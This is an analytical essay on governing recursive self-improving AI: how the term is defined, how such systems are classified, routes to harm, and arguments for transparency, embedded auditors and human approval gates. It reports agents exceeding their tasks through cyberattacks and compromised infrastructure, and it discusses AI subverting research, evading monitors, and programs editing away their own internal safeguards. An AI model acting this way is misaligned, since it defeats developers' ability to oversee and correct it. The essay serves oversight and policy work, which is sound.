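# Governance of self-improving AI: transparency, human oversight and ethical principles, and whether they reduce risk

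## What self-improving AI is and what rules for it are meant to prevent

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps make a more capable one, which then helps make the next. It was a thought experiment for most of the history of AI research. By 2026, the companies that train the most capable models ("frontier developers") were using existing models to do much of the work of designing, training and testing new ones. Some AI agents also rewrite their own memory, tools or code while people are using them. To govern such systems, governments, researchers and the developers themselves have proposed disclosure and audit requirements, human approval for certain steps, and limits that developers announce before they need them. We don't yet know whether any of these measures makes a disaster less likely, and it is hard to test.

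### From Good's argument to present usage

The idea of self-improving AI goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) imagined a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, this machine would design a better machine than any person could, and that machine would design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Even if such a machine is possible, each round of design might not make the next one easier.

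In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then made recursive self-improvement (RSI) a central worry of AI alignment research. This work was theoretical, but in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) argues that RSI is now plausible because frontier systems can program, do research and work coherently for long stretches. He adds that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about how it would turn out.

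The "self" in self-improving AI describes only the structure of the process, according to a footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). The process feeds on its own output, but no single program has to rewrite itself. Not every use of AI in engineering counts as self-improvement. An AI agent that speeds up a piece of chip software improves that software, but it does not make the research process behind it more efficient. Recursive self-improvement "points the research process at itself", according to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this mathematically for a whole AI research operation. In the model, the feedback depends on how much a more capable AI raises later research productivity, how long that benefit takes to arrive, and how quickly further progress gets harder. If the productivity gain is small and the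 difficulty rises steeply, the feedback loop can exist for years without causing explosive growth.

Companies define recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently. Some count any contribution of AI to the next model, while others count only a fully autonomous process, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (September 2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in the article that RSI has been happening for years under the broader definition, since engineers already use one generation of models to write code for the next.

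Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used the term RSI in both senses within a few months. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved the term for a system that could design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and added "We are not there yet." In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that RSI "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic", as quoted by Singh (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. His essay of 30 November puts "full" RSI, with no human involvement, beyond today's AI, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary that reproduces parts of the essay. The word "full" makes this consistent with his September statement.

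OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, makes a similar distinction. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports "progress toward RSI" and says the company does not yet know how to get safely to "full RSI". The first milestone is an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, which OpenAI says it now has. The second is an "automated AI researcher", due by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions with less supervision. Elon Musk of xAI said in March that "every successive model is built by the one before it" but conceded that the process was not fully automated. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has instead described a goal of advanced AI that stays "within limits" and lacks a high degree of autonomy.

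A law that regulated recursive self-improvement (RSI) without defining it would cover every frontier developer today if the term were read loosely, and possibly none if it were read strictly. The terms are clearer if "RSI" means the broad process, "full RSI" means the version without meaningful human involvement, and "automation of AI research" means the share of the research that AI systems do themselves.

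### What the system improves, and who checks

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) offers the most usable classification of self-improving systems so far. It draws on 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts the systems along two axes, one of which is what the system improves: its behaviour in use, the model itself through training, the evaluator used to determine what counts as better, or the research process.

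The Darwin Gödel Machine belongs to the first category, behaviour in use. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model plus the software that gives it prompts, tools and memory. The agent edits its own code, runs the new version against a set of coding tests, and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. It relies on test scores instead of the proof that Schmidhuber's machine required. It is also a self-modifying system, meaning one that makes lasting changes to its own weights (the numbers set during training), prompts, memory, tools or code.

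In Self-Rewarding Language Models, the model instead improves through training. It writes answers, grades them itself, and trains on the grades, so both its answers and its grading change from one round to the next. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves the tests along with the agents, whereas earlier work on self-improving agents assumed that a fixed test stays valid however good the agent gets.

The most striking case involving the research process is A-Evolve-Training, which ran the entire post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model (the stage after initial training) for several weeks without human intervention. People had chosen the objective and the space of options. Over four rounds, the system proposed changes to the data and the recipe, launched training runs, and used the results to decide what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry,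 and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. Partway through, its own development score kept reaching new highs while outside performance stayed flat. The system detected this and began to count a high development score against a candidate.

The other axis is loop closure, which is how much of the cycle of proposing, testing and adopting an improvement runs without a person. With a human in the loop, no change goes ahead until someone approves it. With a human "on the loop", an automatic check such as a test suite evaluates each change, while people audit outcomes and control release. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes.

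These axes separate cases that a single scale of autonomy would treat as the same. When a closed loop speeds up code and a fixed test checks that the code is correct, the test is an outside check on the loop. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement. A loop that also rewrites the test loses that outside check. They call this open-ended RSI and think it carries the main safety stakes. Nearly all the papers they found study the bounded kind, with a human on the loop.

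I would not lean hard on that last finding as a description of frontier developers.

 

The sample consists of preprints, which one person classified. It covers what happens inside the companies only to the extent that they publish it.

### Three routes to harm

The most familiar worry is that AI capabilities will grow faster than anyone can check them. OpenAI warned in its first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 policy on dangerous capabilities, that a self-improving system could produce a "concentrated burst of capability gains" too quick to anticipate or react to (quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*). A July 2026 statement, reproduced in Anthropic co-founder Clark's newsletter, describes "a real risk" of the same kind. Its signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

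Testing a model takes people and time, and a model that writes code faster doesn't provide more of either. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck there. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found that Anthropic's models were improving on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research says a burst of progress would also leave less time to deal with every other AI risk, from misuse to job losses.

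In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) express the worry as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do consequential things and C_control is the combined ability of developers and institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt them. They caution that there is no agreed scale for either quantity, that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, and that a constant one may already be unsafe. Evidence of acceleration therefore shows pressure on the checks but doesn't establish whether they have failed.

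A flaw can also pass from one model to the next. The most widely feared is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Anthropic thinks the rare misalignment in present models could compound as they build successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". If a model grades the answers on which its successor trains, and shares the errors of the model that wrote them, training rewards those errors and makes the successor more confident in them. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop and cite an experiment on self-rewarding training in which the reward favoured the mistakes that the model was surest of. Similarly, when many self-modifying agents share a library of skills, a corrupted skill can spread to all of them.

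This is good evidence that errors can compound in small experiments, but much weaker evidence that a dangerous aim would survive several generations of frontier models, each with its own training and testing. Inheritance could also help people. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, and Anthropic says that sufficiently aligned models might find solutions that people have not.

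The remaining route is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. A model can help build its successor during this period. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that requirements that begin at public deployment therefore miss the risks of automated research. Researchers whom Transformer interviewed in September 2025 thought that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. That was somewhat reassuring at the time, but if progress speeds up, a single release will bring a larger gain in capability.

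An AI system can harm outsiders even if its developer has not released it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, OpenAI agents in an experiment carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. The incident, named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, hardened Amodei's position. OpenAI reports that on 20 July 2026 it temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure.

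### Three families of rules

Transparency rules require a developer to show outsiders what it is doing. The lightest form is publishing documents such as risk reports, in which a developer explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. OpenAI says the law should require companies, including OpenAI, to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. A heavier form is the embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. Amodei argues that such a reviewer can check, at the level of "nuts and bolts", whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow. Transparency is most directly relevant to internal deployment. It does not stop anything by itself, because someone still has to act on what they learn.

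Human oversight rules delay a step until a person approves it or a fixed time has passed. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic now keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to mandate a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The delay is meant to allow time for testing before a model helps develop its successors. But approval is useful only to the extent that the approver understands what they are approving. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a level of understanding below which oversight becomes meaningless.

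Developers can set principles in advance through capability thresholds and model constitutions. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Setting the threshold early lets the developer decide before it faces financial and competitive pressure. Thresholds are hard to write well, however. One AI researcher in a survey of 25 complained, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A model constitution is a written set of principles for the model itself, which the developer trains it to follow in the hope that its good behaviour will carry over to situations where no one is watching.

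Many people reject all of these approaches. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that building self-improving AI is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". By contrast, *RSI Is the New AGI* supports regulating dangerous applications but argues that developers should improve the underlying technology as fast as they can.

### Four levels of evidence

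Claims that a rule "works" conflate four levels of success. At the first level, a government or developer adopts the rule. At the second, developers follow it. At the third, the rule leads a developer to act differently than it otherwise would have. At the highest level, the rule reduces harm.

OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model shows that a company can adopt a safety policy and change its decisions under it without clearly reducing risk. The company had adopted its Preparedness Framework years earlier. On 7 August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and by its own account it followed the policy and confined the model to higher-security research environments. The following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. But the allocation to other models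 rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Whether this reduced risk depends on whether the work on other models was less dangerous than the Astra work it replaced, which the figures on computing power don't show.

For rare disasters, the top level is almost impossible to reach by counting events. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year and a rule halves it. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent without the rule and 95 per cent with it, so such a decade would be weak evidence that the rule works. Ruling out a 1 per cent annual risk with 95 per cent confidence from the record alone would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. That calculation assumes the risk stays constant, but developers replace their models every few months.

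Comparing developers doesn't reliably show whether rules reduce accidents. There are only a handful of developers, and a cautious company may both adopt more rules and have fewer accidents for reasons unrelated to the rules. Disclosure requirements further distort the comparison because they can raise the number of known incidents even as the actual number falls.

The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of near misses, smaller incidents, and flaws that a reviewer caught before a model went into use. These are worth counting because they happen often enough to compare. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step of a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path, and the same caution applies to prevention. A rule that demonstrably reduces unauthorised actions by agents in testing has blocked an early step on some paths. How much that lowers the chance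 of a catastrophe depends on which other paths remain open.

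## The case for transparency and outside auditing

A handful of companies hold most of the evidence about automated AI research. Supporters of transparency want governments to obtain it before settling on stricter rules. Without it, officials could design a waiting period or capability limit that is too weak to help, or one that slows useful research without making anyone safer.

### What governments don't know

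Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) state this position most fully in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Alan Chan works at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. His 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026).

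The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress in months or less. Whether better software alone could set one off depends partly on the returns to research effort, or r. Once AI did all the research, the growth of the AI workforce would speed progress up, while the rising difficulty of finding new ideas would slow it down. The value of r depends on the balance between these two effects. If r is below 1, progress fades. If r is exactly 1, the pace holds steady, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there.

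For the three areas of AI research with usable historical data, the paper cites best estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it. Both assumptions are large, and the estimates are very uncertain. To improve the estimates, researchers need to know how companies divide their research spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research. Developers have these figures in their accounts, so a reporting requirement could narrow one of the main uncertainties in the debate at little cost.

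Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore make visibility their first priority. They want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports, to governments and outside auditors, on three subjects:

- whether an explosion is likely, including how far computing power, data and slow training runs hold progress back;
- whether one has begun, including the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of efficiency gains;
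- whether people still have control, including how a company decides to widen internal deployment, where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, and which incidents have involved internal systems.

Besides requiring reports, governments could require independent tests before companies use AI systems internally, or place auditors inside certain companies. The strictest requirements would apply to companies whose systems are among the most capable at AI research or pass some threshold of that ability.

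The paper's other recommendations go well beyond disclosure. It suggests constraining an explosion through safety conditions for continued development, limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period, isolated computing environments for some automated research, and the means to pause particular workloads in data centres. It also asks countries to share incident reports and develop ways to verify agreements on the pace of progress. It recommends preparing society with emergency plans and safeguards on governments' own use of AI. The paper warns that a government could abuse a badly written rule to slow every company except a favourite, a risk that applies to most of these powers.

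Support for transparency and outside auditing extends to people who oppose most other rules. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, doubts that officials could currently write safety standards that improve on what developers already do, and thinks they would probably make things worse. But he argues in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026) against trusting the companies blindly. In his most conservative scenario, automated research still brings noticeably better models every one to two months, instead of every three to four.

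### From a measurement to a decision

Transparency can reduce risk only if a company measures something relevant and discloses it honestly, someone able to judge the information checks it, and a person with authority makes a different decision as a result.

Suppose a developer lets AI agents start training runs, and the share of their code with serious defects after human review rises from 1 to 4 per cent in three months. An auditor who receives that figure could confirm the rise by sampling the code, and discover that reviewers have stopped reading most of what they approve. The developer's board might then restrict what agents can start on their own, or an insurer might refuse cover until it does. If reporting the figure, confirming it, finding the cause and acting on it each succeeded 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about 41 per cent of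 the time.

Transparency often fails at the first step, which is reporting. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published that October by the US research institute RAND, found no systematic industry reporting on how much research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's own ideas. Several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish such figures, but each chooses what to count. The paper concludes that no one can say clearly how much AI is accelerating its own development, and it looks for policies that would perform well across a range of plausible trajectories.

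They also give a security reason for transparency. Research agents inside a company have access to its most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future AI systems. Outsiders can't judge that risk without knowing where these agents work and what they are allowed to access.

There is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to develop thresholds and escalation procedures. A government could therefore receive excellent data and still have no plan for using it.

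### What a company could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Some track how much research AI does and how fast AI is improving, and others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Four of the five authors were working at GovAI.

Automation could narrow or widen that gap. AI agents leave detailed logs and free up researchers' time, which makes oversight easier. But they also produce far more work to check, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors.

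The table covers half of the metrics, with the authors' own ratings of how sensitive each would be for a company to share.

| Metric | What it could reveal | How it could mislead | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | AI taking over paid human work | Larger training runs or dearer chips also raise it | Moderate |
| Division of computing power among training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Growing use of AI researchers inside the company | Customer demand and efficiency gains also change it | High |
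| How researchers spend their time, from tracking software | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Software misses mental effort and work away from the screen | Low to moderate |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions, from staff surveys | How far people still decide on training runs and releases | Staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputation | High |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | How many errors get past reviewers | Existing checks may catch human errors more easily than AI errors | Moderate to high |
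| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | A growing need for oversight | Systems that hide their actions lower the count | Moderate to high |
| Lists of what AI systems may do without approval | Where a person no longer has to agree | Staff may grant exceptions or approve without looking | Moderate to high |

The share of spending that goes to computing is among the easiest measures to collect, since companies already track it for budgets and tax, but it is easy to misread. A company that spends $2 billion on research staff and $6 billion on computing has a share of 75 per cent. If it spends another $4 billion on a larger training run, the share rises to 83 per cent, even though AI has taken over none of the staff's work. A breakdown of how the company uses its computing power would help, because it would show that the extra money went to training rather than to AI researchers. But a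 breakthrough in efficiency could let AI researchers run on less computing power, and their share of it might then fall even as they did more work.

Oversight metrics also work best in combination. A company can instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a sealed copy of its research environment and record what percentage of the attempts its monitors catch. A high percentage suggests that the monitors work, but it is weak evidence about whether the system would try sabotage unprompted. The number of real subversion attempts is better evidence of that, although the company can count only the ones it detects. A drop in that number would therefore not be reassuring if the monitors were doing badly in tests.

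Headcount is an ambiguous measure of automation. Fewer researchers could be a sign of automation, but people may become more valuable just before AI can replace them, since each one directs more machine work. If a company automated almost everything but people still set the direction of research, progress might not speed up much. Automating that last task could then accelerate progress sharply while the metrics barely changed. Most of these metrics also record automation only after it has happened.

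I think this limits the case for gathering evidence first. That case supports collecting data now, but it gives no reason to postpone emergency planning until the data look alarming. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept this, and they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

### Why disclosure needs an auditor

A company that fears regulation has a reason to understate how much it has automated, and it would collect most of these figures itself. Ball compares this with corporate accounts. If the law made Walmart publish its income but auditing did not exist, investors would have no good reason to believe the number. In his view, trust comes mostly from the institution that checks the disclosure, and much less from the legal duty to disclose.

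Ball's model is financial auditing, which is largely private. Accounting firms check a company's books against standards set by a private non-profit, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the arrangement. Ball estimates that the average audit fee is below 0.1 per cent of a public company's revenue, a figure he got by having OpenAI's Codex analyse regulatory data and then checking it against web searches. He wants similar bodies to verify that AI developers do what they have publicly said about safety and security. A law could require this verification, or an insurer could make it a condition of covering a developer's liability.

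Ball's example is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Within 24 hours The Midas Project, an AI safety organisation, accused the company of breaking California's new disclosure law. The argument took place on social media because there was no trusted body to decide what OpenAI's safety policy required.

One weakness of the comparison with accounting is that AI auditors don't yet have agreed standards to check against. They can tell whether a developer follows its own policy, but a developer with a weak policy could easily pass that audit, so for now an audit is better evidence of honesty than of safety. Ball hopes that auditors would help develop technical standards as they worked.

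Ball also warns that audits could cost so much that new companies stay out of the market, that the industry could capture its auditors, and that audits could become box-ticking. He discloses that he is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of private governance, that he advises the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute without pay, and that he holds a small stake in an AI insurance start-up he also advises.

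Supporters of auditing disagree about how much expertise the government itself needs. Ball wants private auditors under federal oversight because governments struggle to recruit experts and buy technology. Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), thinks private verifiers would still rely on some technical competence inside government. That seems right to me, since officials need to understand an audit to tell a rigorous auditor from a lenient one.

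Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose a budget for that competence in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. They ask Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year. They also recommend that developers publish information about trends and risks in automated research, and that Congress legislate for incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Whistleblowers matter here because they can reveal information that a company left out of its reports.

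### What disclosure laws cover

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. One clause applies fairly directly to automated research: Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that a developer must describe how it handles catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of this risk. Ball writes that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is very similar and also covers internal use.

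These clauses close part of the gap left by rules that apply only when a company releases a model. But both laws let the developer decide what the safeguards are. A company could describe its approach to internal risk at length without saying what fraction of its research is done by AI, or how often its agents misbehave. Neither law provides a way to check in advance that a company follows its own plan. Early drafts of both required audits, but didn't specify who would do them, what qualifications the auditors would need or how they would stay financially independent. Legislators removed the provisions, and Ball, who supports auditing, still thinks that was probably for the best.

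The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. It also requires some disclosure of the computing power used in training, which many developers stopped publishing in 2024. In July 2025, the European Commission issued a voluntary code of practice that sets out how companies can comply. The Act's duties centre on models that companies place on the EU market, so it is less clear how far they apply to models that developers still use only internally.

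Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules, including the two state laws and the EU code, either don't cover internal AI research adequately or don't specify which indicators to report. The second problem is the important one for the state laws, and legislators could fix it by adding a short list of required indicators to the existing duties.

### Evaluators inside the company

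An auditor who sees only what a company chooses to send may never learn what to ask for. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. Amodei proposed them for AI developers in his September 2026 essay, and OpenAI has promised something similar. Other industries adopted the idea earlier. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and the federal agency that supervises national banks.

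The first arrangement whose terms are public began in October 2026, when Anthropic opened its offices to METR, which had already reviewed several of its risk reports. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outsiders deep access and lets them publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also signed the voluntary White House Accord, which commits it to working with external auditors or evaluators.

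Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute a redaction in public without revealing what was removed. Anthropic has also encouraged staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

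Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but, like METR, may publish without approval. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. "Independent evaluation" can therefore mean very different things even within one company, and a reader of any such review should first find out who had the final say over publication.

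These terms were contentious. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more flexible as they went on. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers let outside reviewers interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. Private interviews matter because employees may not volunteer concerns in front of a manager.

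Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the company still chooses its evaluator, which experts cited in the Reuters report see as a threat to independence. An evaluator that hopes other developers will invite it has a reason to be accommodating. Unlike METR, which can only publish its findings, bank examiners have authority from the state. A bank can't refuse them, and their agency can order it to change its practices.

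A frontier lab is also hard to audit because of its scale. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell notes that large banks get rotating teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. This is a security vendor's comment, not a study, but the problem will grow if AI agents multiply the amount of research to review. Six people couldn't certify everything the company does, but they could investigate a few important questions well, such as whether agents can start training runs without approval.

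### The objection that disclosure helps competitors

Developers have good reason to protect some of this information. Rivals who know how a company divides its computing power can tell how large its resources are and how productively it uses them. Details of how an AI system evaded monitoring could help an attacker, and a public record of AI's role in major decisions would expose a company's strategy. If only the most careful developer disclosed such things, it would also put itself at a disadvantage to less careful ones.

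Much of this objection concerns public disclosure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies report the more sensitive metrics to governments confidentially, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public, and suggest sharing some of them only with auditors. A mandatory rule would also spread the burden across every company it covered.

Industry totals give limited confidentiality when the industry has so few companies. If only two reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. With four, individual figures would be harder to work out, but the average would also hide one reckless company among three careful ones. Industry totals are therefore useful for tracking the pace of automation, but finding dangerous practices requires figures for each company, which an auditor or regulator can keep confidential.

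A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Model architecture, which Anthropic keeps from METR, is a plausible example. If a developer adopted a new design that made its models' reasoning harder for people to follow, the design would be both a trade secret and a safety problem. Inspectors of banks and nuclear plants see secrets under a legal duty not to disclose them. A similar duty for AI evaluators, with penalties for leaks, would answer most of the commercial objection to sharing such details with them.

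## The case for human approval and waiting periods

An embedded evaluator can discover that a company's agents are starting training runs without permission and still have no power to stop the next one. Supporters of human approval want to establish that power before anything goes wrong, with a rule that a developer can't take certain steps until a particular person agrees.

The best argument for human approval and waiting periods is that a mistake is easier to correct before a new model helps build its successor than after. Suppose the model tends to hide failed tests. While nobody is using it, its developer can retrain or delete it. Once it has written code for its successor, chosen some of the training data and graded some of the answers, the developer has to find and recheck all of that work, and may have to discard the successor too. Requiring approval puts a human decision just before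 that work begins, while the problem is still easy to correct. But someone who has to decide on the day training ends knows very little about the model, so a waiting period is meant to give them time to learn more.

### The Beijing statement and the EU's oversight article

Chinese and Western scientists made the plainest demand for human approval in March 2024, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers a system that creates a new one of similar or greater ability, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by leaving the old model unchanged. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the 24 signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua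 Bengio and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs.

The statement limits what a system "should be able to" do, so a company policy that tells staff to approve each change wouldn't be enough if the system could technically proceed without approval. It also requires human "assistance", which means more than signing off. But it doesn't say how often people must approve. The A-Evolve-Training system ran a model's post-training for weeks by itself after people chose the objective and the options. This arguably met the approval requirement if one approval at the start is enough, but if every adopted change needs its own approval, the system crossed the red line in every round. A law based on the statement would have to specify which is required.

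To enforce its red lines, IDAIS wants governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. It would be up to developers to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, using rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. In its later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, IDAIS asks developers to show this to their national authorities. Neither that statement nor the earlier one is legally binding.

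The European Union's AI Act does require human oversight, but its rule is aimed at "high-risk" AI systems in use. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They include sensitive applications such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, listed in Annex III, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, under Annex I. The duty begins on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III group and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I group, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

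According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to monitor, interpret and override such a system, and must be aware of the danger of relying on it too much. These requirements mostly give people the power to intervene. The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, comes closer to requiring approval, because at least two competent people must verify critical decisions, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

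A frontier developer's use of a model to build its successor is in neither group. Article 14 would apply to a hiring tool that rewrote its own scoring rules while in use, but not to the automated research that produced the model inside the tool. For recursive self-improvement, the article is useful mainly as a precedent for writing human control into law.

### Why the gate has to lie outside the program

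A rule can't constrain a program that can delete it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) express this mathematically in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a July preprint from Beijing Normal University and the research group Swarma Research.

The argument starts from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation. For any computable procedure f that turns one program's code into another's, the theorem guarantees that some program e behaves exactly as the program f(e) does. In effect, a program can obtain its own source code and work on it.

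Zhang and colleagues choose a procedure with three stages. The program simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, an evaluator V scores the result, and a modifier M uses the score to write new code:

new code = M(V(simulation of old code))

The new program then repeats the process. They prove that a program of this kind can reach any other source code through a finite series of edits. It can even replace the part that does the editing. That part can't safely overwrite itself with arbitrary code while running, but it can install a substitute and hand over to it within three steps.

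A safety rule inside the program is code that the program can edit, so some series of edits removes it. An evaluator that rejects all such edits gives no permanent protection, because the program can change the evaluator first. The program also can't guarantee that its edits are improvements, because by Rice's theorem no general procedure can decide this for arbitrary changes to a program. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards must sit outside the program's "write perimeter", meaning everything it can change.

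The proof shows what such a program could reach in an idealised form, not what it is likely to do. Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed language models can access and control their own weights. But the theorem applies directly to the ordinary code around the model, which some agents already rewrite. Even without the theorem, an instruction to ask for permission is unreliable if the agent can edit the file that contains it.

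### Whether a person has to hold the gate

Zhang and colleagues also describe human and institutional oversight as "presently the only" boundary of the right kind, and call keeping a human in the loop a "structural necessity", but their mathematics doesn't establish this.

An agent could propose changes to its own code but run on servers that accept only digitally signed versions. A separate computer would test each proposal and sign the ones that pass. Because the agent couldn't reach that computer or its signing key, it couldn't alter the approval process, even though no person would take part in individual decisions. Zhang and colleagues themselves allow for something similar, saying that a set of laws for self-evolving agents could work if the "harness", the software around the agent, enforced them.

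Rice's theorem is not a reason to prefer human approval to automatic checks. Neither people nor machines have a method for judging every possible program, and an approval process doesn't need one, because it can reject any change it can't verify. An automatic check that required proof of a safety property would reject many good changes, but it would preserve that property.

A better argument for human approval is that an automatic gate checks only what its designers thought to test. A test suite that measures whether code gives the right answers will pass a version that also copies itself to an outside server, unless someone has written a test for that. A person reading the change might notice the copying. But automated systems can also catch some problems, as when A-Evolve-Training detected without human help that its development score had stopped tracking outside performance.

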